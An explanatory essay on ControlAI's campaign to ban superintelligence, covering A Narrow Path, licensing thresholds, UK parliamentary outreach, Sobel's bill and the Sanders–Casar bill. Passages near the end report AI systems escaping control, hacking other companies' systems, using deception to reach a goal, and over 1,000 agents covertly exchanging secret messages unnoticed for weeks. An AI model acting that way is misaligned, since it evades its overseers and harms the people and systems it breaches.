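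Readers were also disappointed with what *The Compendium* asked of them. One complained that it called AI the most important issue in the world and then recommended posting on Twitter and talking to friends. This reader wanted bolder suggestions, and knew of about ten people who had left technical research in the past year to help policymakers understand AI. The reader thought these people were probably achieving far more than they would have in research. A co-author replied that he and his colleagues had cut a section on how such efforts could add up to preventing extinction, because they could not get it right in time. He added that joining government was good and necessary.

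### The three phases of A Narrow Path

*A Narrow Path* is a much more specific proposal. It takes extinction risk as given and describes measures that countries would adopt together, without one country imposing them on the rest.

A Narrow Path proposes three phases. In the first, Safety, countries would immediately set up new laws and institutions. If governments implement these well, nobody should be able to build a superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, Stability, countries would create international institutions to keep these controls in place despite political rivalry, and to stop states or private groups from developing dangerous AI in secret. One of these institutions would be GUARD, a joint research project on alignment. In the final phase, Flourishing, scientists would learn to measure and predict intelligence, and engineers would use that knowledge to build powerful AI that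 stays under human control.

So the plan has a goal beyond the ban. The Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* covers the benefits of narrow AI and the need for a science of intelligence as well as the dangers. ControlAI's public demand that nobody ever create superintelligence doesn't include this further goal.

### Prohibitions and licences

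The Safety phase would prohibit superintelligence itself and three things that could lead to it or make it harder to control. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated brief for governments, describes very similar rules in a shorter form and attaches numbers to them:

- AI systems must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- AI systems must not improve or develop other AI systems.
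- AI systems must not be able to escape the environment assigned to them. The regulator could also forbid access to outside networks that the developer had authorised, if it judged the access unsafe.
- Nobody may develop or deploy an "unbounded" AI, meaning one without a safety case. A safety case is a robust argument that the system will not use its dangerous abilities.

The rule on superintelligence is stricter than its name suggests, because it would prohibit systems that are somewhat better than people at general tasks, long before they could overpower a nation. The rule on unbounded AI would legally require every developer to build systems with known limits, which is the aim of cognitive emulation.

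A licensing system would support the prohibitions. Under the ControlAI brief, a developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the same threshold poses a systemic risk. A data centre that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second would need a compute licence, and would have to track its chips and check who its customers are. A company that builds an application on a licensed model would need an application licence, granted automatically unless the company made the model significantly more capable.

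A data centre just below the limit of 10¹⁷ operations a second would need 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years, to reach 10²⁵ operations. So a developer could hardly use one unlicensed centre to train a leading model in secret, though it could try to combine several.

The brief sets no computation threshold above which all training would be illegal. In this respect it is milder than Miotti and Wasil's 2023 scheme, which included a moratorium threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later proposed a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²².

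*A Narrow Path* proposes that national regulators, independent of political decisions, enforce the rules. They could stop a training run, permanently revoke a licence, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. A treaty would commit countries to the same prohibitions, so a developer could not escape them by moving abroad.

### One training run under the rules

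Suppose a company wants to train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about as many as outsiders attribute to the original GPT-4. It rents 10,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run would take

(2 × 10²⁵) ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 58 days. The data centre performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, 40 times the limit, so its owner needs a compute licence and has to know who is renting the chips. The company needs a training licence because the run is twice the size that triggers one. It submits a plan that describes the risks and explains how it would shut the model down.

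In the sixth week, the engineers notice that the unfinished model writes excellent code, and they want it to rewrite the program that trains it. The company is not allowed to do this, even with a licence, because an AI would be improving an AI. The rule could be hard to apply in less obvious cases. If an engineer asks a chatbot to find a bug in the training program and then fixes it by hand, the regulator has to decide whether the chatbot improved the model.

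When training ends, the company has to present a safety case. It might report that the model refused to help with a cyberattack in each of 10,000 tests. A strict regulator would reply, as Miotti had warned in 2023, that passing tests does not prove a model safe. It would then have to forbid the model, because nobody can currently give a stronger guarantee for a large neural network. A lenient regulator would accept the tests, and the law would then work much like the scaling policies that ControlAI campaigned against in 2023. The plan's severity depends largely on whether the regulator accepts such tests, and a compute threshold cannot settle that.

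If the regulator approves the model, a hospital can quickly start using it to schedule appointments. A security firm would need a full review if it gave the model new tools and made it far better at breaking into computers.

The company might instead limit its run to 9 × 10²⁴ operations to avoid needing a training licence. It would still need a licensed data centre, and the four prohibitions would still apply, but the regulator would have no chance to examine the model before training.

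### Criticism of the plan

In June 2025, ControlAI and Apart Research, a group that organises research events on AI safety, invited people to look for weaknesses in the plan. In *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Giftson T (2025) examined six of the plan's policies and found vague definitions, technically unsound rules on AI capabilities and too few incentives for states to join. The licensing system also seemed unfair to some applicants, and the plan did not prepare for rare, extreme events. Giftson T proposed that oversight should begin with chip manufacturing.

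Another participant asked how the treaty would work in China and doubted that a regulator there could be independent of the government. The participant recalled China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, when local officials in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions and switched off monitoring equipment to protect their industries. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors. Local officials might protect a successful AI company in the same way.

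China's nuclear power industry offered a more hopeful example, because international inspectors work there alongside competent agencies that answer to the Communist Party. The participant therefore recommended asking for verification and competence rather than independence. Keeping countries in the treaty would be harder, because China has a reason to comply while it needs foreign chips but would lose less by leaving once it could make its own. The participant also thought the United States and its companies might be the bigger obstacle for now.

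Supporters of strict rules have also disagreed about how to design them. In the March 2025 version of *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, describes *A Narrow Path* as more centralised and more reliant on prohibition than his own plan, though both are meant to prevent superintelligence.

AI progress since 2024 has especially weakened the training threshold. By 2025 the Chinese models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 had nearly matched much larger Western models with far less training computation. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 also perform better when they use more computation to answer a question, which a limit on training does not cover. A developer could therefore stay below 10²⁵ operations and still produce a model that the regulator would want to examine. The compute licence is less affected because it covers a large data centre whether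 its chips are training a model or running one.

### What remains for alignment research

*The Compendium* said that current alignment efforts were not on track and that solving the problem could cost up to trillions of dollars. Leahy had hoped to spend a billion when Conjecture opened in 2022. He was already pessimistic then about the time available, so the main change was in how he and his colleagues hoped to get more of it. *A Narrow Path* proposed making the developers of dangerous AI wait, whereas Conjecture had tried to work faster than they did.

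*A Narrow Path* aims for a ban of 20 years, far less than the hundred years in which Leahy once thought researchers could solve alignment. Governments would probably have to extend the ban, or researchers would have to lower their aims. In a podcast interview also called *The Compendium*, Leahy and Alfour discussed three levels of safety: alignment, corrigibility (people can correct a system or switch it off) and boundedness. Boundedness is the least ambitious, and the ControlAI brief would require it by law. Leahy and Alfour also discussed the shortcomings of current methods for achieving it.

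A ban would also make some alignment research harder. In 2022, Conjecture wanted to train near-frontier models for safety research. Under the proposed rules, a new company with the same plan could study small models freely but would need the regulator's permission to train the near-frontier ones, from which it expected to learn the most.

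## ControlAI's campaign in the UK Parliament

Soon after publishing *A Narrow Path* in October 2024, ControlAI began taking its case to members of the UK Parliament one at a time. It calls this method the Direct Institutional Plan, or DIP. Staff write policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They explain extinction risk to lawmakers, officials, journalists and others who influence policy, and ask each of them to take a public position.

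The parliamentary campaign was a break with the deepfake campaign, which had started from a problem most people already recognised. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that ControlAI now works only on extinction risk. They think people who only dislike AI in general would settle for weak policies that still let developers build superintelligence.

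### From a cold email to a speech

The most detailed account of the method in Westminster is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They let ControlAI comment on a draft, and they declare the conflict of interest.

The work has five steps. An adviser writes to an MP or a member of the House of Lords without prior contact. If the member agrees to meet, the adviser explains the risk and then asks them to put their name to a short campaign statement. The fourth step is a public statement in the member's own words, such as an article or a speech, and the fifth is parliamentary action, such as a debate, an amendment or a bill.

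About three full-time advisers did this work, starting in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings, including a briefing for the Prime Minister's office. About 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. At that rate, even 160 meetings with different politicians would have produced only about 78 supporters. ControlAI had 125 by then, so many had probably signed by email or before their meeting. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list also sent more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza estimates that these led directly to only five to ten signatures.

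Miotti and colleagues think the main obstacle is that lawmakers have never heard the problem explained plainly, and that a single honest conversation is often enough. The conversion rate fits this explanation. However, politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email, so ControlAI could not expect to persuade half of Parliament by briefing everyone.

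### What supporters sign

ControlAI's three-paragraph *Campaign Statement* says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called for reducing extinction risk to be a global priority. It praises specialised AI for its uses in science and medicine, but says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It calls on the UK to keep its promise to "introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

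Supporters therefore ask for binding regulation, not a ban. An MP could sign in the hope of a law requiring developers to submit their models for testing, and still oppose any ban. Signing does not commit the MP to believing in extinction risk, since the statement's first paragraph only reports what others have said.

The promise comes from Labour's 2024 election manifesto. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quotes its pledge of "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. Labour MPs could therefore sign without going beyond their party's programme, and signing also gave opposition MPs a way to criticise the government for not delivering it.

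Even supporters of the campaign sometimes confuse the two demands. In a debate in January 2026, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said that more than 100 parliamentarians backed the campaign, then listed a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence among its proposals. ControlAI does propose such a ban, but the text the parliamentarians signed does not mention one.

ControlAI meets the standard of candour that Leahy and Alfour set in 2023, because it openly calls for a prohibition on its website. But the milder wording of its UK statement is easier to sign, so the number of supporters is weak evidence of how many lawmakers want a ban. In Germany, ControlAI uses a statement that includes a call for an international prohibition.

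### How many have signed

California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reported that ControlAI passed 100 supporters in the second week of December 2025, a year after the first emails. In a spring 2026 post, Miotti and colleagues gave the figure as 110 in one passage and 120 in another, perhaps because they had updated only one. lgonza counted 125 on 5 May, and in August ControlAI still gave the total as "over 125".

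These figures include members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, who cannot vote on bills at Westminster. Of the 125 supporters in May, 32 sat in those legislatures, and the other 93 were split almost equally between MPs and peers (members of the House of Lords). ControlAI's website listed slightly fewer names that month: 44 MPs, 44 peers and the same 32 devolved members. About 7% of the 650-seat House of Commons had signed.

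ControlAI says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers since November 2024, a total that includes the United States, Canada and Germany as well as the UK. Its figure for the UK alone is more than 150. The British total does not include its Canadian supporters, who number about 30.

### Two debates in the House of Lords

The first debate took place on 8 January 2026 in Grand Committee, which meets away from the main chamber, and lasted 52 minutes (transcript in Parallel Parliament, 2026). It was prompted by a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, about AI systems that might one day evade human control. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, gave the opening speech, which ControlAI had helped him prepare. He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and champion an international agreement to prohibit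 it.

Twelve peers spoke besides the minister, and nine of them were on ControlAI's list of supporters by May. Only Fairfax and Lord Goldsmith explicitly called for a prohibition, though Baroness Cass said she agreed with almost everything in Fairfax's speech. Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister whose name is first on ControlAI's list, made the much more modest request for an agreed definition of AGI, better international coordination and a clearer idea of what alignment would mean in practice. He also quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, which is usually used to argue for developing AI faster.

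Baroness Harding offered a British precedent for making rules before a technology arrives. In the 1980s, a committee under Mary Warnock proposed banning experiments on human embryos beyond 14 days, at a time when scientists could keep embryos alive for only a couple of days. The rule has lasted 40 years and shows that a country can set a moral limit in advance and still do well in the field. But the embryo rule worked in Britain regardless of what other countries allowed, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control abroad would endanger people in Britain too.

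Lord Leong, speaking for the government, said regulators should mostly deal with AI at the point of use. A medical regulator, for example, would oversee AI in hospitals. Clement-Jones asked whether this would let developers of general-purpose AI escape regulation. Leong replied that ministers were still working out at what level to regulate, and that he personally doubted one bill could cover everything. He also pointed to the government's AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 leading models, and to a fund of up to £15 million for alignment research.

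Three weeks later, on 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked in the main chamber whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. He too thanked ControlAI for its support. He argued that states had agreed on nuclear arms control during the Cold War and later on a ban on chemical weapons. He also noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had just said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined.

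In the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), five of the ten peers who spoke besides the minister wanted a moratorium or prohibition. Four of those five, and none of the others, were on ControlAI's list by May. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the Trump administration would probably obstruct it. Lord Tarassenko called a moratorium unenforceable and suggested that the law should instead compel companies to open their models to the AI Security Institute, which relied on voluntary agreements. Lord Patel did not think moratoriums work, and Lord Stevenson hoped the government had no plan to suppress the technology.

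Lord Markham, a Conservative, raised the hardest objection, which was that North Korea got nuclear weapons even though they need huge, visible facilities, and superintelligence would be much easier to build in secret. He thought a one-sided moratorium would restrain the West while North Korea or al-Qaeda carried on. Hunt had asked for an international moratorium, so part of Markham's objection addressed a different proposal. The claim about secrecy was also doubtful in 2026, when training a leading model took a large data centre full of advanced chips. Goldsmith had pointed out in the first debate that very few machines in the world can make those chips, which gives governments a place to monitor and intervene. Markham's worry would become more serious if better training methods greatly reduced the number of chips needed.

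The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, did not say whether Britain would seek a moratorium. She described the work of the AI Security Institute and the government's plans for AI investment, including more than £500 million for British start-ups, and said she could not speculate about legislation.

Neither debate led to a vote, since peers use this kind of short debate to question ministers, but both put extinction risk on the parliamentary record. ControlAI tracks such results by counting public declarations in which a lawmaker, after a personal briefing from its staff, explicitly mentions extinction risk from AI or preventing superintelligence. Miotti and colleagues put the UK total at 21.

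This measure is stricter than counting signatures, because the lawmaker has to make the point in an article or speech. But it shows only that the briefing came first. A peer who already worried about superintelligence, met ControlAI in March and gave a speech in April would count the same as one ControlAI had persuaded.

### From an off switch to a ban

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, has taken every step in ControlAI's method. He signed the campaign statement, and in December 2025 he argued on LabourList for regulation that would steer companies away from uncontrollable superintelligence. On 18 March 2026, he proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, to a government cyber security bill. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru co-sponsored the amendment.

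The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* stresses that the amendment also defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This power would not prevent anyone from building such a system. It might also be used too late, since a superintelligence that had escaped its data centre would survive the shutdown. The Commons had not yet considered the amendment by early May.

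ControlAI also wanted an outright ban. It had written a complete bill with help from parliamentary lawyers, presented it to the Prime Minister's office and advertised on its website for a parliamentarian to introduce it. Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes him telling the Commons that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

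The draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage the security of the UK because it is capable of neutralising, displacing, circumventing or subverting the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Any ban has to choose between measuring a system's abilities and measuring its power, and this definition mostly measures power. A brilliant mathematical system that posed no threat to those institutions would be legal, while a narrow hacking program that could paralyse the police might count as a superintelligence.

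Developing, deploying or operating such a system would be a crime. So would taking reckless risks of developing one. But courts could hardly wait until a system was able to defeat the army, so the draft also restricts three kinds of "precursor":

- **Resources.** The Home Secretary would have to monitor computing power. Large suppliers would record who uses their chips, how much they use and, as far as they know, for what purpose.
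- **Skills.** Developers would have to take precautions against making AI materially better at four things when acting by itself: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and developing weapons or other high-risk technology.
- **Accelerants.** Nobody could intentionally pursue AI that carries out AI research largely by itself.

These rules would cover much more than superintelligence. For example, a London company might train a model to break into banks' computer systems unaided, so that the banks can find and fix their weak points. If the model were materially better at this than the previous one, the company would have deliberately improved a precursor skill, which the draft treats as helping to develop superintelligence. The directors could face life imprisonment, and their good intentions would be no defence. The company also could not rely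 on a voluntary safety code, such as the kind of scaling policy that ControlAI opposed in 2023.

The rule on automated research is the part of the draft that most directly targets the process that could produce a superintelligence, but it would also affect work that developers already do. An engineer might ask an AI agent to design and test twenty training methods overnight and continue with the best. Unless a person approved the agent's choices before each important stage, the engineer could be committing a crime with the same maximum sentence as building a superintelligence.

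A company convicted of a serious offence could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would also have to order the forfeiture of the model and other relevant materials, and usually their destruction.

The draft leaves much of the detail to the Home Secretary, who would have to write the precautions and justify them to Parliament. Unlike the licensing scheme ControlAI has proposed to governments, it sets no computation limit above which a developer needs permission. It applies only to activities carried out or directed in the UK, so an American company could still train a superintelligence in Texas. The draft would therefore also require the government to seek a worldwide ban and to hold at least one ministerial meeting on the subject every six months.

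Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives ordinary MPs a few minutes to argue for legislation they want. It is a private member's bill, so it comes from an individual MP, not the government. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that such bills have little chance without government support and that MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue. On the day the bill was introduced, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support it but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security.

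### The letter to Burnham and his answer

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who had taken office that summer. They asked him to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The signatories included the Labour MP John McDonnell, the former Northern Ireland first minister Arlene Foster and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026). Fifteen of the signatories had been government ministers.

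This letter is much better evidence of support for a ban than the campaign statement is. If all the signatories had come from ControlAI's 93 Westminster supporters, about three quarters of that group would have moved from supporting regulation to supporting prohibition. The true share is somewhat lower, because at least one signatory, the broadcaster and peer Floella Benjamin, was not on the list in May. Even so, dozens of lawmakers who had signed a fairly cautious statement seem to have been willing to back a ban.

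The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading, when MPs would first debate its principles, was due on Friday 13 November. The Commons rarely gives backbench bills much time on such days, and an opponent can often delay one by talking until the day's sitting ends.

On 30 November, Burnham took questions from the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who chair other committees. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the MP Liam Byrne asked him about companies that use AI to improve AI without people involved. Burnham read from a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute. In it, the institute warned that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. The institute was highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build better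 AI with no human involvement.

Burnham wanted the day to be "the start of a new conversation about AI". In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he calls on nations to unite behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes his plan for a "Manchester Compact" during the G20 presidency, with provisions for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

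Burnham's principle is close to ControlAI's language, but it is a different policy. Suppose a company builds a system that could overpower the state and reports that its off switch worked in all 500 tests. The company could claim that humans remain in control, and an independent checker might agree. Under Sobel's bill, the system would still be illegal because it could overpower the state. Burnham's principle would amount to a ban only if governments decided that nobody can reliably control a superintelligence. The AI Security Institute had moved some way towards that view. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's judgement that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will work on more powerful systems.

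### How much of this was ControlAI's doing

The government's tone changed considerably over a year. In December 2025, a junior minister wrote in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that there was much uncertainty about superintelligence but that its possibility "must be taken seriously". In July 2026, when peers asked about AI legislation, the government pointed to a bill to make regulation better for growth, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That month Baroness Berger, who supports ControlAI's campaign, welcomed Burnham's decision to let the AI minister attend cabinet, but told Fortune (2026) that she still wanted formal recognition of the threat from superintelligence. By November the Prime Minister was asking other countries to agree on human control, but Britain had still not adopted a ban.

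ControlAI's influence is clearest in what individual lawmakers said and proposed. It wrote Sobel's bill, advised on the March amendment and helped Fairfax prepare his speech. Without ControlAI, the bill, amendment and speech might not have existed, or might have taken a different form.

ControlAI's part in the growth of support is hard to measure. lgonza compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and found that ControlAI recruited about 94 lawmakers a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned in 2011 for a referendum on membership of the European Union, recruited 87, while Zero Hour, a climate campaign, averaged about 45 a year over five and a half years. By this measure, ControlAI was among the fastest campaigns, and it had a small staff and an unfamiliar subject.

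The comparison overstates ControlAI's relative speed, though. The People's Pledge figure counts only MPs, and ControlAI had recruited about 46 MPs in 16 months, or roughly 35 a year. Zero Hour counts both MPs and peers, and on that basis ControlAI recruited about 70 a year. That is still faster than Zero Hour's average, but the average includes Zero Hour's later years, and recruitment usually slows once a campaign has signed up the most sympathetic members. Friends of the Earth began campaigning for a climate law in 2005 and got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, and Parliament passed the law in 2008. The campaign had the support of about 200,000 letter-writers and a coalition of more than 100 organisations.

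AI incidents also changed opinion. By January 2026, peers were citing a cyber-espionage campaign in which Chinese state-backed hackers had used Anthropic's model for most of the work. When Sobel introduced his bill, Pinsent Masons linked it to recent disclosures of AI systems taking sophisticated actions nobody had asked for, including one that used deception to reach its goal. A week before Burnham's appearance in November, attackers struck the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with help from AI.

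lgonza accepts that some lawmakers might have reached the same views without a briefing, but still thinks ControlAI was the main cause, since lawmakers had spoken out so strongly about extinction risk only in the UK. This is a good argument for the period up to May 2026. The incidents were news in many countries, and a British coalition of this size needs a British explanation. It is weaker for the September letter, because by then the incidents had become more serious and Sobel's bill had given lawmakers something definite to support. ControlAI had written that bill and published the letter, but the signatories may have been responding to the news as well.

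The case that ControlAI influenced Burnham is weaker still. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI briefed the Prime Minister's office before May 2026, apparently under Burnham's predecessor. Burnham relied on the AI Security Institute's letter, and Byrne says many of the principles Burnham announced were in a report that Byrne's committee had published two weeks earlier. Burnham used the G20 presidency, as the lawmakers' letter had asked, but he chose a compact on human control instead of the prohibition they wanted.

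## ControlAI's expansion abroad and its $50 million plan

### Canada and Washington

In 2025, ControlAI began campaigning in North America with the method it had developed in Westminster. Its one employee in Canada had no previous experience in policy. Miotti and colleagues write in their plan of April 2026 that the campaign briefed 89 Canadian lawmakers in about half a year. In February, the employee held more meetings with representatives than any other advocate or corporate lobbyist.

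ControlAI also takes credit for several parliamentary hearings on the risks of AI. Leahy and Alfour testified about extinction risk to the ethics committee of the Canadian House of Commons in December 2025, three months before Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing. Miotti testified to the same committee in March 2026, and Leahy testified to a Senate committee in April. Other witnesses included Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI.

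About 30 Canadian lawmakers support ControlAI's campaign. That is roughly a third of the number it had briefed by April, and a lower share than in Britain. Miotti and colleagues call Canada the best proof that their method works without exceptional staff. The Canadian results are good evidence that a newcomer can get meetings, but much weaker evidence about whether the meetings change what a government does.

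Competition for lawmakers' time is stronger in Washington. In the five months before the plan appeared, one ControlAI employee, joined near the end by a second, briefed more than 90 congressional offices and met in person with 18 members of Congress, about 3% of the 535 voting members. Miotti and colleagues admit that even with far more money, their advocates might spend much of their time with staff rather than lawmakers.

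Leahy now leads this work from Washington. On its US page, ControlAI describes itself as strictly non-partisan and says it does not support moratoriums on data centres, because they do not deal with extinction risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, it supported a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives for an AI "kill switch". The bill would let regulators respond to a dangerous system in stages, from limiting its capabilities or access to shutting it down completely. Companies would also have to report certain incidents and preserve the model's weights for investigators. The bill resembles the British amendment that ControlAI helped to draft.

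### The Sanders and Casar bill

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

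In its announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders justified the bill mainly by citing recent accidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. At OpenAI, more than 1,000 AI agents had gotten onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice.

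*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, gave two definitions of superintelligence. The first was a system that could match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second was a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition would have covered AGI, which only has to match human performance. The bill itself seems narrower, since *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes its test as exceeding human performance in most domains or tasks.

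Under ControlAI's British bill, a ban would depend mostly on whether a system could overpower the state. The American bill would also ban any system that outperformed people at most tasks, even if it had no means of threatening anyone. Such a system would probably be legal under the British bill.

The bill would also prohibit systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. The scope of the ban would depend largely on how regulators interpret these terms. A strict reading would prohibit even a model that bluffs well at poker, because it can deceive humans.

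The bill would immediately stop development of advanced AI, which its official summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. ControlAI's own scheme would require a training licence from the same level, so a company planning a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations could apply for permission. Under the bill, that company would have to wait until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules.

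The pause has no fixed length, so the executive has a lot of power over it. An administration that wanted a long pause could leave posts in the department empty, while one that disliked the law could fill them quickly and write weak rules. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolution.

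The department would work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence. Some critics, including people in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without such an agreement. Sanders compared the task to nuclear arms control and pointed out that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. But he considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group that had supported the kill-switch bill alongside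 ControlAI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Miotti responded to the bill with a post titled "The First American Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI Is Here". ControlAI drafted the British bill, as Pinsent Masons reported, but neither Sanders' announcement of the American bill nor the one-page summary mentions the organisation. Its briefings in Congress may have made the idea of a ban more familiar, but the sponsors cite the summer's accidents as their reason for the bill.

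### Awareness as the obstacle

The case for briefing lawmakers one by one rests on an idea that Alfour set out in a February 2026 essay, "The Spectre haunting the 'AI Safety' Community". He and his colleagues at ControlAI think most people have never heard the extinction risk explained in plain terms and find it easy to understand when they do. They disagree with the many people worried about extinction who assume that the public would never understand a plain explanation and must be persuaded through clever schemes.

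Whether lawmakers have rejected the argument or never heard it matters for how a campaign spends its money. Almost any competent briefing could win supporters among lawmakers who have never heard it, but more briefings would achieve little with those who have rejected it, and campaigners would need better arguments or more political pressure. Miotti and colleagues say that ControlAI had met lawmakers more than 300 times, and that in most cases nobody had explained extinction risk to them before. Most had also not heard of the 2023 statement on extinction risk that the heads of the leading AI companies signed.

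They blame experts for this, much as Leahy and Alfour did in 2023. Their example is an exchange between Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and an American senator. Altman had once written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The senator asked whether he had been thinking of jobs, and Altman talked about employment without correcting the senator.

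The plan also describes how awareness could lead to a treaty. Governments negotiate treaties through their executive branch, whose officials rarely take bold positions by themselves. These officials respond to legislators, the news, voters, and conversations with colleagues and family. They could ignore pressure that came only from one small faction, so Miotti and colleagues want people throughout society to know about extinction risk.

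They also want this awareness to be specifically about extinction. A ban would slow the improvement of general-purpose AI and make countries lose economic and military advantages, and they think only the danger of extinction would persuade governments to accept those losses.

ControlAI's experience supports the first part of this argument better than the second. Many lawmakers evidently had not heard the case, and many signed once they had. But the British statement asks only for binding regulation, so the signatures do not show that politicians would give up a military advantage for a ban.

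### What $50 million would buy

Miotti and colleagues model their method on a sales funnel. A software company might count how many people see an advertisement, ask for a demonstration and buy, then try to raise the share who move from each step to the next. ControlAI does the same with briefings, signatures and public declarations. Miotti and colleagues want the measures to be so clear that a recent graduate could take one number and "make it go up". They contrast this method with "artisanal" work, such as writing a successful book, which depends on exceptional people and is hard to repeat.

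A reader asked how ControlAI would avoid pursuing numerical targets that were no longer useful, and was told that the organization had already changed its goals when it found better ones, for example by counting public declarations as well as signatures.

With $50 million a year, ControlAI would hire about 18 people to brief Congress. The authors think this team could meet every member within three to six months. ControlAI's record of 18 members per employee in five months suggests it would take longer. At that rate, 18 employees would need more than eight months to brief all 535 members, and later members might be harder to reach than the first 18. Miotti expects new employees to do better than the first because they start with tested materials and can point to lawmakers who already support the campaign.

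ControlAI would also match its British campaign in every other G7 country and in the institutions of the European Union, and it would spend about $16 million on advertising. YouTube charges roughly $9 per thousand views on average, so that sum would buy

$16,000,000 ÷ $9 × 1,000 ≈ 1.8 billion views.

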